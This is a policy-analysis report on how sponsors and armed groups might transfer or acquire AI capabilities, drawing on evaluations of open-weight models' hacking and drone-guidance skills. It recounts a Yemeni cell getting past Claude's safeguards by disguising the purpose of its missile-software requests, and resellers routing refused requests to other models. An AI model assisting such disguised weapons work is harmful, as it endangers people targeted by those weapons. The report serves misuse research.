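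These attacks only partly support Smeets's argument. The NSA did lose a valuable exploit, as he would expect once others learned of it. But huge numbers of machines were still vulnerable when WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch and NotPetya 105 days after. An exploit can keep working against poorly defended targets long after it has lost its value against well-defended ones.

Even without a leak, a state may expose its code to rivals by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that hackers linked to China had been using versions of some of the same NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers had published anything. Symantec did not know how the hackers had got the tools but thought they might have reconstructed them after seeing them in an attack.

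### Spyware for sale

Companies also sell finished hacking services. Spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group can take over a phone and read its messages. Weber notes that such firms give governments abilities they would be very unlikely to develop alone. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, finds that this market has helped states start hacking programmes when their allies would not supply the tools, expertise or training. The reluctance Smeets describes has created business for private sellers.

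The Atlantic Council's *Surveillance Technology at the Fair* found that many surveillance and intrusion companies sell to NATO's adversaries as well as to its members. But their customers are overwhelmingly governments. The firms need export licences in many countries (the Wassenaar Arrangement has covered some of their products since 2013), and they could lose the rest of their business by selling to a militia. Few small groups could afford their products anyway. A price list that the New York Times published in 2016 showed NSO charging $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 installation fee.

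The more likely danger is that a government customer passes the spyware on. In 2020 Cécile Schilis-Gallego and Nina Lakhani reported in the Guardian (cited by Handler) that corrupt Mexican officials had helped drug cartels obtain the spyware. Their source was a senior American drug-enforcement official, which gives the claim some authority but is little evidence of how often this happened. Vendors can also lose control of their products. In 2015 someone broke into the Italian company Hacking Team and published its files, and within days criminals were using exploits from them.

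Governments that buy exploits can't be sure of exclusive access either. Smeets warns in *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* that a broker may resell an exploit, or that its developer may offer it to several brokers.

### Why armed groups gained so little

From April 2017, any armed group could download tools that the NSA had kept secret for years. Investigators have traced attacks with those tools to North Korea, Russia and ordinary criminals, but have not publicly traced a major one to an armed group. Armed groups may have used the tools on a small scale without being noticed.

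One possible reason is that the leak supplied only exploits and tools, two of Smeets's five elements. North Korea, Russia and some criminals already had the other three (people, infrastructure and organisation), but most armed groups did not. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019) describes sophisticated tools as widely available from companies, criminals and free public sources, so by then code was probably not what these groups lacked most.

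This explanation is less convincing for Hamas, which had capable hackers and kept improving. Hamas may have had little use for EternalBlue. It wanted to know where Israeli soldiers were and what equipment they had, and it learned this through a fake football app. A worm is hard to aim, would probably have damaged Palestinian networks as well, and is a less dependable way to frighten people than rockets. WannaCry wasn't a good way to raise money either, since its operators collected only about $140,000.

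Fear of retaliation may also have played a part. In May 2019, after stopping an attempted attack, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas's hackers. But Hamas kept hacking, so the threat did not deter it from spying.

Lack of skill probably explains most of the restraint among small groups, while lack of interest explains more of it among large ones. An AI model that can do an operator's work makes up for a lack of skill but not a lack of interest.

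### Weights do not wear out

Model weights are as easy to copy as a leaked exploit and as hard to recall. Both are only part of a capability, but a model, unlike an exploit, can supply some of the missing expertise. AI agents already carry out parts of real intrusions. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) write in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* that in cyber warfare "skill is the weapon", and ask what happens if agents make that skill widely available.

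Exploits also lose value through use in a way that models do not. Microsoft could issue one patch that blocked EternalBlue wherever people installed it, but no single repair would make a leaked model useless. If a militia runs a model that its sponsor gave it, the sponsor's own copy works as well as before. In the inequality, $uV$ therefore falls almost to zero, which largely removes the main reason Smeets gives for not sharing exploits. Defenders will still patch individual flaws that the model finds, perhaps with the help of the same model, but the militia can then use its copy to look for others.

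## What a sponsor could hand over when the capability is AI

A sponsor could give an armed group a model's weights and still keep its own copy, but it may fear retaliation or what the group will do with the model later. It could also run the model itself and give the group an account, supply a weapon with AI built in, pass on finished products such as target lists, or send trainers with software adapted to the group's needs.

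### Weights and accounts

A group that receives weights has to find computers to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the group needs at least thirteen chips just to load the model. A diesel generator can supply the roughly nine kilowatts they draw, but the chips cost several hundred thousand dollars and need someone who can keep them running. A model with eight billion parameters can run on a good laptop. A sponsor can send a large model's weights over the internet, but it may have to smuggle the hardware.

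Once a sponsor hands over a model's weights, it can't take them back or stop the group from copying them for an ally. It can only stop sending newer versions, and withholding those will matter more as other models improve. A captured copy of a public model reveals almost nothing about a sponsor. If only one government had the model, that government becomes the obvious suspect, although someone could have stolen it.

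A sponsor could give the group an account on a model that the sponsor runs. The group then needs only a network connection and someone who can ask useful questions and check the answers. The sponsor can close the account in seconds or restrict what the model will do. The group can share its password and keep the model's output, but it never has a copy of the model.

An account also lets the sponsor read every request the group makes. Sponsors usually struggle to find out what their clients are doing, and they could learn a good deal about the group's plans from these requests. A group that values its independence would dislike being watched this way. An enemy's spies might also copy the records on the sponsor's servers, or notice the regular traffic between the group and the sponsor.

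### Weapons, target lists and trainers

According to Kempkey and colleagues, Russia's Lancet, a drone that can circle an area before attacking, carries a small Nvidia computer that recognises targets in the last phase of flight. Such a drone may hit its target even after a jammer has cut the pilot's link. Jammers helped end the Islamic State's drone campaign in 2017, so this capability could be very useful to an armed group.

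A group that receives such a drone needs a launch crew and a rough idea of where the target is, but no knowledge of AI. The sponsor cannot recall the drones it has delivered, though it can refuse to replace them once the group has used them up. Copying one requires extracting the software, finding the chips and building the aircraft, which is easier for a state than for a militia. The United States, for example, copied a captured Iranian Shahed to make its own attack drone, LUCAS. Drone wreckage gives investigators physical parts to trace.

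A sponsor that sends only target lists keeps its model and most of its secrets at home. The group needs weapons that can reach the targets and a safe way to receive messages. Anyone can copy a list, but a ship's position is out of date within hours, while a refinery's stays correct for years. The messages may leave little trace if nobody intercepts them, but an enemy might become suspicious if a group suddenly began hitting things it had no way to see.

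Trainers need pupils with some technical education and somewhere safe to teach. They are harder to hide than files because they travel and an enemy can capture them. A sponsor can bring its trainers home, but the pupils keep the skills and the software and can pass both on. Iran may already have enough people in place to provide this training. Cohen, Lillis and Atwood report in *US expands intel, targeting support for Saudi campaign against Iranian ally* (CNN, September 2026) that American officials believed hundreds of Revolutionary Guard officers were in Yemen with the Houthis.

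The table lists the five forms. Its entries are judgements based on how each technology works, because there are no recorded cases.

| What the sponsor gives | What the group must supply | Can the sponsor withdraw it? | How easily can the group pass it on? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Computers, power, its own data, skilled staff | No, but it can stop updates | Very easily, as a perfect copy | Little if the model is public, strong if only one state had it |
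| Account | A connection, its own data, someone who can check answers | Yes, at once | It can share the login and the answers, but not the model | Server records and network traffic |
| Weapon with AI inside | A launch crew and rough target information | Only future deliveries | Hard to copy, though it can give away spare weapons | Wreckage with identifiable parts |
| Target lists | Weapons with enough range, secure communications | Yes, by sending no more | Easily, but many lists soon go out of date | Messages, and strikes the group could not have planned alone |
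| Trainers with adapted software | Educated recruits, computers, a safe place | The trainers, but not the skills or software | Easily, by teaching and copying | Travel, captured trainers and the software itself |

### The targeting service for Saudi Arabia

In September 2026 the United States was helping Saudi Arabia in its war against the Houthis. The help was something between giving it an account and supplying it with finished intelligence. Saudi Arabia is a state, so this was not sponsorship of an armed group, but it gives an idea of what a lender has to provide.

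One American official told CNN that the United States had helped the Saudis use a targeting tool that shows officers the battlefield in real time. The official compared it to the Pentagon's Maven system. Cohen and colleagues do not describe the tool as AI, so classifying it as AI depends on this comparison. Another source mentioned "geospatial" support for strikes. A week later, AFP's *US task force aiding Saudis with intel, planning support* reported that an American official had confirmed that the task force existed.

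Maven began in 2017 as a project to analyse drone images by computer. The software company Palantir makes the current version, the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a live picture of the battlefield, shared by all users, in which people check the labels AI has attached to objects. CSIS estimates that the system now has roughly 80,000 users. During the war with Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

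Such a system can save a great deal of labour. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. But this comparison covers only the targeting teams, and the smaller team still depends on the people who run the satellites, aircraft and data centres.

Even with the tool, the United States sent between 100 and 200 people to Saudi Arabia. According to AGSI's *AI Is Reshaping the Yemen Battlefield* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, the American support draws on classified intelligence, satellite images, advanced sensors, cloud computing and experienced staff. A militia has almost none of these. The software would be of little use to it without data, so a sponsor would have to supply the data too or send finished target lists. Few sponsors collect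 as much data as the United States does.

American forces shared intelligence but did not take part in strikes or refuel Saudi aircraft. One official told CNN that many in the military were wary of too close an association with the Saudi campaign, especially if a strike killed civilians, as earlier US-supported Saudi bombing had. Washington could end the service at any time, but it would still share the blame for past strikes. A revocable service therefore reduces the risk of later misuse but does little to protect the sponsor from retaliation or blame for what the recipient has already done.

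### Whether sponsors will prefer what they can take back

The theory of sponsorship predicts that a sponsor will offer accounts and target lists, which it can withdraw, more readily than weights and training. The American service fits this prediction but is weak evidence for it. The United States had other good reasons to keep the system under its own control, including the need to keep its intelligence secret, and it trusts Saudi Arabia more than most sponsors trust a militia.

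Iran's record with weapons is a harder test, and much of it goes against the prediction. The Century Foundation divides Iran's support for armed groups into four stages: Cultivate, Fight, Strike and Build. In the Strike stage, a group receives finished long-range weapons, and in the Build stage, it learns to make its own from commercial parts. The Houthis have reached the Build stage, and Iran cannot take back their workshops or the knowledge of how to use them.

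Iran seems to seek control in other ways. Its training courses help it identify recruits who are both capable and loyal, and its advisers work beside some commanders for years. The Century Foundation argues that each stage binds a group more closely to Iran and its other clients. Iran has still lost some authority, and the Middle East Institute describes the network as more durable but "less controllable for Tehran".

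The prediction may hold better for AI than it did for drones. Iran taught its clients to build weapons largely because navies kept intercepting its shipments. An account on an AI system doesn't have to be shipped, so a sponsor could give one to a militia 2,000 kilometres away and keep the power to revoke it.

A sponsor might still hand over weights in two situations. The first is when the sponsor is itself under attack, as Iran has been in 2026. A client group that depends on an Iranian data centre would lose its AI if a missile hit the building, so it would have good reason to ask for its own copy. The second is when the sponsor's model is no better than one the group can download. Closing the group's account would then do it very little harm, so the sponsor would lose no influence by handing over the weights.

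The prediction would be wrong if sponsors with strong private models regularly gave clients the weights when an account would have served the same purpose. Kempkey and colleagues have not yet observed states passing AI capabilities to armed groups in any form, so the prediction cannot yet be tested directly.

### Which sponsors have strong models

American companies build the strongest general-purpose models, and Chinese companies build the best open-weight ones. Iran, the most active sponsor in the recent record of missile and drone transfers, has no developer at that level, and neither do Russia, Pakistan, Qatar or North Korea. The best general-purpose model that one of these governments could give an armed group is probably an open-weight model from abroad, perhaps with some additional training.

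Patrons and frontier developers overlap, however. The United States has the strongest models and long experience as a sponsor, having armed the Afghan mujahideen, UNITA and selected Syrian rebels. But American companies hold the weights, and the government uses the models under contract. AGSI reports that before the war with Iran, the Pentagon had brought Claude into classified work through Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. An American administration that wanted to help a rebel group with AI could most easily send it finished intelligence. It would probably need a company's consent to give the group an account on that company's model. To provide the weights, it would have to persuade or force the company to hand its most valuable property to people whom neither of them controlled.

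China backed insurgents in several Asian countries during the Cold War, but in the recent missile and drone cases, Chinese goods have mostly reached armed groups through commercial sellers and other governments. Chinese AI is also likely to reach such groups without Beijing's help, since they can download the published models.

A small program trained only to pick out vehicles or ships in camera images can run on a computer inside a drone, so a weapon that recognises targets doesn't need a frontier model. Russia and Ukraine have both used machine vision in their war. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Both states have also helped armed groups, Russia in Georgia in the 1990s and Ukraine, reportedly, in Syria in 2024. Supplying an AI-guided drone would be much easier for them than supplying a leading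 general-purpose model.

Iran might acquire this technology from Russia. Kempkey and colleagues describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a community that trades battlefield lessons and develops some systems together. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that makes Shahed-type drones. If they go, North Korea, which has also exported weapons to armed groups or to states under embargo, will gain experience making long-range drones.

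### Stolen, resold and adapted models

A sponsor without a strong model could try to steal one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to help keep the weights of the most advanced models from "rogue actors", their term for both terrorist groups and small pariah states. Grouping the two makes sense because a pariah state may pass on what it steals. The paper treats known flaws in a developer's computers as a manageable technical problem. Insiders are harder to guard against, including those who would leak weights for ideological reasons. The paper also calls for governments to know where advanced chips are, which would make it harder for a thief to run a large model.

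As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, so there was no known stolen model for a sponsor to pass on. A state that did steal one would have a reason not to share it, because if the weights were found in a militia's hands, the developer would learn of the theft. The developer would then look for the weakness the thieves had used and fix it, and the state might lose its chance to steal the next model. The same fear of exposing a secret method discourages states from sharing exploits.

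Reselling access is easier. A sponsor could buy accounts on a foreign company's model through intermediaries and let the group use them. But the company would see the requests and control the accounts, so the sponsor would lose most of the benefits of running the service itself. It would contribute little more than money and false identities, which a well-organised group can arrange alone. The sponsor could also use purchased access for distillation and give the group the resulting model. This would require a capable research team, and the imitation might be no better than a model the group could download.

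Adapting a published model is probably the most realistic option for Iran. A general model is unlikely to include details such as how a particular Iranian drone engine fails in desert heat or how a Houthi crew solved the problem, but Iran may well have them. The Century Foundation points out that each war in which Iran's clients have flown its drones has produced data on how they perform against air defences. Iran's contribution would be this kind of data, and a model trained on it could do part of an instructor's job.

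But the data would also make the model riskier to hand over, because an enemy that captured the weights could query the model and learn some of what Iran had trained it on. An unmodified public model doesn't carry this risk, since it contains none of the sponsor's secrets. A careful sponsor would therefore keep its adapted model on its own computers, or remove the most sensitive material before sending it.

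### What has reached armed groups so far

Kempkey and colleagues examined capability transfer as part of a study of whether smaller wars increase the danger of catastrophic terrorism. They set out the causal steps from a war to an attack and then divided the expected harm into three factors:

$$\text{expected harm} = R_{\text{attempt}} \times R_{\text{success}} \times S$$

The factors are how often groups attempt catastrophic attacks, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much harm a successful attack does. The researchers judged how transfer from conflict zones affects each factor, using published research, historical cases and their own reasoning about future AI. They gave the results on the scale British intelligence analysts use, where "likely or probable" means a chance of roughly 55% to 75%.

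Kempkey and colleagues think transfer is likely to raise the success rate in the near term, and highly likely to do so as AI advances. They think the number of attempts is unlikely to rise, because better skills don't give a group a new motive. They also think attacks are unlikely to become more harmful for now, since the known transfers have involved conventional skills, but they consider this a "realistic possibility" if AI capabilities begin to move along the same routes. They have moderate confidence in this part of their analysis, because they regard the evidence that skills are transferred as strong but the extension to AI as an inference.

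These probabilities concern only whether a factor rises, and Kempkey and colleagues warn that a very likely rise could still be small. They also assume that armed groups will gain access to sufficiently capable AI, and they do not forecast when. They treat the routes as constant, although they acknowledge in a footnote that AI may create new ones. Transferring an account across a border without any fighter or smuggler would be an example.

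They come close to describing a transfer of AI-era military experience when they write that lessons from Shahed drones in Ukraine feed back into systems that Iran later hands to the Houthis and Hezbollah. The article they cite dates from November 2022, about two months after Russia began using the drones there. It can support an expectation that Iran would pass the lessons on, but it is too early to show that Iran has done so. In any case, the lessons would concern drone design and tactics, which need not involve AI.

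Drone swarms may be the most concrete way for AI to start moving from sponsors to armed groups. By 2025, some Ukrainian units had software that let one operator choose a target while several drones coordinated the attack among themselves. People who learn to use it could teach others, as experienced drone pilots already do. The drones that Ukraine reportedly sent to Syria in 2024 were not swarm drones.

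Conflict Armament Research documented more than 800 missile and drone components from ships seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, so investigators have had a fair chance to find AI guidance in weapons bound for the Houthis. The published summary of its *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* describes a continuing supply of Iranian materiel and the multipurpose parts that the missiles rely on, but does not mention AI guidance. Experts quoted in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026) nonetheless call the arsenal a "direct threat" to shipping.

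There is still no confirmed public case of a sponsor supplying the Houthis with an AI-guided weapon. Khabar Agency's *Seized Iranian Shipment Reveals Advanced Technology for Houthi Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an anti-Houthi force said a seized Iranian shipment contained specialised components for unmanned boats. But the force is a party to the war, and a person may steer an unmanned boat by radio. It is less certain whether Hezbollah and the Iraqi militias have received AI-guided weapons. The Century Foundation compares the drones Iran gives them mainly by range and by how hard they are to build, so its comparison doesn't establish what software they carry.

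No AI guidance was found in the Houthi seizures, which is moderately good evidence that Iran wasn't sending much of it in those years. A computer like the Lancet's is distinctive, and experienced investigators would probably recognise it. But they could more easily miss recognition software on an ordinary processor, and navies intercept only some of the shipments.

Iran may also have seen little need for AI guidance. A drone can reach an oil refinery by satellite navigation because the refinery doesn't move. AI guidance would help most against moving ships and where jamming blocks navigation signals, so investigators should look for it first after those kinds of attacks.

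## What armed groups can obtain without a sponsor

Iran has no leading AI model of its own to give its clients, and the foreign models it could adapt for them are free to download, so an armed group with no sponsor can get them too. Such a group can also use a commercial service under a false name, and the best commercial models are still ahead of any that can be downloaded. How much a group gains depends on how good the models are, what it takes to run them and whether it has people who can use the answers.

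### The open-weight gap

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail the frontier by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each one's score on a broad index of ability. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes as the company's flagship, was 64 days behind in November. Several other large open releases since 2024 were two to six months behind. Because a downloaded model doesn't improve, the lag grows each day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December the lag had reached 93 days.

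Other measures give a slightly wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025.

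All these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy access to. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That makes little difference to an armed group, which can't use those models, but defenders with early access to them could have more time than the comparisons indicate.

At times, downloadable models nearly match the best hosted ones. K3.1 Pro was first available only through Moonshot's own service. When it launched there in October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored it 55, ahead of three leading American models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December another Claude model, Fable 5.2, had a clear lead. But for a short time after K3.1 Pro's weights came out, an armed group that wanted only general ability would have had little reason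 to use a hosted model through a false account instead of downloading K3.1 Pro.

### Hacking with a downloaded model

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023, measured it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

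The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were released (UK AISI / CAISI 2026). They report that K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On a separate set of 41 tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working exploits, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

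Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar gap for October 2026, when GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, was six to seven months behind.

The number of months matters less to an armed group than whether a model can do what the group wants. According to the joint test, K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run bank would be a much harder target. But many organisations are poorly defended, and GLM-5.3 can already do some work that used to require a specialist. In October Epoch AI used it to build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 per release attacked.

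Moonshot seems to have noticed the concern. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before publishing the weights. This could work better than teaching a model to refuse, because users can't extract knowledge the model never learned. None of the hacking tests described here covered K3.1 Pro, so they don't show whether the cut worked.

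### What it takes to run one

Kimi K3 is free, but running it requires expensive hardware. *Kimi K3*, an article from Vast.ai, a company that rents out computing power, puts the model's weights at about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can hold them, though the article says such a machine costs too much for many teams. A group using older 80-gigabyte chips would need at least 18 just to load the model. A movement that taxes a province could afford this hardware if it found a seller, but a cell of a dozen people probably could not.

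One cheaper option for a smaller group is to pay a company to run an open-weight model. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with $85 for Claude. The host can close the group's account, but the group can take the same model to another host, which it cannot do with Claude.

An armed group could run a weaker model on its own computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer can run a model about as capable as the best of late 2025. No company can see how they use it or shut it down.

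### How readily models help

A model may be able to provide dangerous information but refuse to do so. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, published a pilot benchmark in July 2026 that measured how often models comply with requests for help. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation has catalogued, and each came in versions that differed only in the user's stated purpose. The testers asked each question once and did not argue with a refusal.

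Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help, defined as more than a competent person could have found in a similar time by searching the web. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. They complied with 17% to 42% of requests depending on the stated purpose, although the technical content was identical. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about planning and staying hidden, which take up far more of a terrorist group's time.

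The sample includes small and old models, so the overall figure is not an estimate for the best ones. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the downloadable models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, those two could account for up to seven percentage points of the overall figure. But asking only once must have lowered the figure, since real users can keep trying.

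Closed models were not consistently safer than open-weight ones. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. A helpful answer is also only a first step, and the benchmark graded text without testing whether anyone could use it to carry out a plan.

### A weapons workshop in northern Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the fullest public account of a weapons programme that relied on a hosted model. The northern Yemen cell that used Claude was working on a guided rocket designed to home in on its target at the end of its flight, a multistage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles. One version in that family included a hypersonic glide vehicle, a warhead that manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound.

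Claude wrote the guidance and control software in place of software engineers. This software works out where a weapon is, where it should be going and how to steer it there. The cell's members ran several copies of Claude at once and managed them like a small team, with one writing the code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell disguised the purpose of its work and got enough through to continue.

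Within hours of test-firing the guided rocket, the members returned to Claude to ask what had gone wrong, which suggests that the test failed. Anthropic describes no flight test of the other two weapons. A stated range of 2,000 kilometres may have been little more than a goal.

The quick return to Claude may matter most, because a model that can analyse a failed flight the same afternoon could replace some of the help Iran gives its clients by passing on lessons from other wars. There is no record of whether Claude's explanation was correct.

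Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies. By then the cell had built a set of simulation tools that ran offline and needed neither Claude nor commercial engineering software. The ban didn't disable those tools, but the cell could no longer use Claude to extend them or find faults in them.

Anthropic does not say that the cell belonged to the Houthis or any other organisation. The Houthis are the obvious suspects because they control most of northern Yemen, but location is weak evidence of who employed the engineers. If the engineers were Houthis, Iran had supplied their movement with drones for about a decade, so the case would not show what a group can do without a sponsor. Anthropic also notes that the people in its weapons cases already had the relevant expertise and hardware. Claude seems to have replaced scarce programmers, but not the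 workshop, the rocket motors or the people who knew how to build them.

### Could a downloaded model have done the same work?

After losing its accounts, a cell like this would probably turn to an open-weight model. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives some idea of how much worse off the cell would be. Each model had to write flight software for a small simulated drone, with a dozen or so tries and a chance to study the results and revise the software after each flight. The table gives the share of flights that succeeded for three Claude models and Kimi K3. In the first two tasks the drone had to hit a vehicle, and in the others it had to drop a payload within five metres of a target.

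| Task | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit the same vehicle at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Drop on a still target | Nearly 100% | 92% | 83% | 92% |
| Drop on a moving target | 76% | 77% | 53% | Under half |
| Drop on a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | Almost none | Almost none |

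K3 was good at dropping objects on stationary targets, which armed groups can already do by hand. It was poor at steering a drone into a vehicle, even a parked one. Whenever the testers jammed or faked the satellite-navigation signal, K3 missed its destination by more than 100 metres, so it would have been little help against jammers like those the Islamic State faced. Opus 5 came within five metres on about a third of flights when the signal was missing. No model could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys.

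K3 came closer to the leading models at finding people. Given a week of someone's posts, it typically located their home to within about 26 kilometres, compared with 20 for the best Claude model. It was nearly as good as the leading models at matching social media accounts that belonged to the same person, except in the hardest cases. When locating photographs, its typical error was 385 kilometres, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview, but it placed 17% of them within a kilometre. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a set of posts that a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read.

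On this evidence, a group that relies on downloaded models can expect more help with intelligence work than with guided weapons. Open-weight models may therefore endanger an informer or a local official with public online accounts more than they endanger an armoured column.

The drone tests took place only in a simplified simulation, and the social media accounts were artificial. Anthropic also sells closed models, so it benefits from a finding that open models are both weaker and worrying. But the tests probably understate what a group could do with K3, because the models worked alone. A human partner could have caught many of the errors that held the weaker models back. K3 is also no longer the best model available to download. The tests did not cover rocket software, which the Yemen cell needed.

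### How closed models feed open ones

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones partly because their makers train them on the closed models' outputs, a method called distillation. If a company publishes the weights of a model trained this way, anyone can download some of the closed model's capabilities. An armed group can then use them without a false account on the closed model's service or a research team of its own.

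Anthropic's September figures are far larger than the 16 million exchanges it reported in February. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and has published the weights of many of them. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to make nearly three million exchanges a day. It focused on written-out reasoning in areas such as software engineering and long, many-step tasks, and Anthropic says the results went into three generations of Qwen. Anthropic attributes another 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot, which makes Kimi.

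Anthropic also reports from its own research that a model trained on copied exchanges with Claude can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges barely touch on those subjects, because better general reasoning helps there too. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the new model.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, though it says it has high confidence in them. They also do not show how much of the open models' progress comes from copying. Alibaba and Moonshot employ many capable researchers, and without distillation their models might be only a few months further behind.

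Distillation may also help explain why open models are weaker at hacking than at most other things, as The Decoder suggested after the joint test of K3. A company can copy only what the closed model outputs. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, tried to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable, but it gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results and turned to models it considered less well protected. If this explanation is right, a closed model's safeguards both stop its own customers from misusing it and slow the spread of the same skill to models that anyone can download. The explanation is only partial, since Zhipu got some of what it wanted elsewhere and GLM-5.3 went on to lead the open models in hacking.

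### Buying access from a reseller

The networks that serve these companies also sell to other customers. Anthropic found one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In another case, a platform sold scientists covert access to Claude in countries where it is not available. When Claude refused a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

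An armed group could use the same services without learning how to deceive Anthropic, because the reseller does the deceiving. But the group would have to trust the reseller with its conversations. Some of these networks save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies as training material, so a militia's questions about its weapons could reach a company it has never heard of.

Choosing a Chinese service instead may not protect the group from American monitoring. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. The requests included data from a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry and surveillance footage handled by someone with likely ties to the Chinese military. If those users could not tell which company was reading their requests, a militia probably couldn't either. The group could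 avoid this problem only by running a model on its own computers.

Ordinary criminals already carry out cyberattacks by combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that such attacks had risen markedly since September. It considered them faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

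The leak of American hacking tools in 2017 seems to have done little for armed groups, many of which lacked people with the skill to use them. AI now gives criminals some of that skill. In one case that Anthropic describes, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. As far as Anthropic could tell, no state backed them. However, they were experienced thieves who knew what was worth stealing and how to make money from it.

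### Reasons to expect slow uptake

Armed groups may be slow to take up what is available because they tend to be conservative about weapons. A fighter who trusts an untested method may die, and a group loses recruits and money when an attack fails in public. Truck bombs, rifles and rockets work well enough for most purposes, and groups have usually preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to repair. Generative AI may at first only help them do familiar things faster.

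A small model that runs on a laptop is cheap and simple, and an armed group can try it on low-risk work such as translation or propaganda before trusting it with anything dangerous. Organisations that are usually cautious about new technology can also change quickly in wartime, as the Islamic State did when it took up drones.

The need for secrecy is a bigger obstacle for a clandestine cell than for a movement that holds territory. The Yemen case became public because the cell's work passed through Anthropic's computers, and other groups will have read about it. Running a large model privately avoids that risk but requires buying conspicuous hardware and keeping it powered in one place, where an enemy can bomb it. A model helps most when it has the group's own information, such as maps, names and test results. Cells survive by keeping such information apart, so gathering it on one machine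 would remove some of their protection. The Houthis, by contrast, already run weapons factories under bombardment, and a server room would be a fairly small addition.

The shortage of skilled people may last longest. The users in the weapons cases that Anthropic published were already specialists. In another of these cases, a small team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones and got as far as loading some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic linked the team to a regional university and judged that they were freelancers, not part of the Russian state, though they claimed state funding. Both this team and the Yemen cell knew what to ask for and could tell when an answer was wrong. Someone without that background can get fluent instructions from the same model and not know which step will fail.

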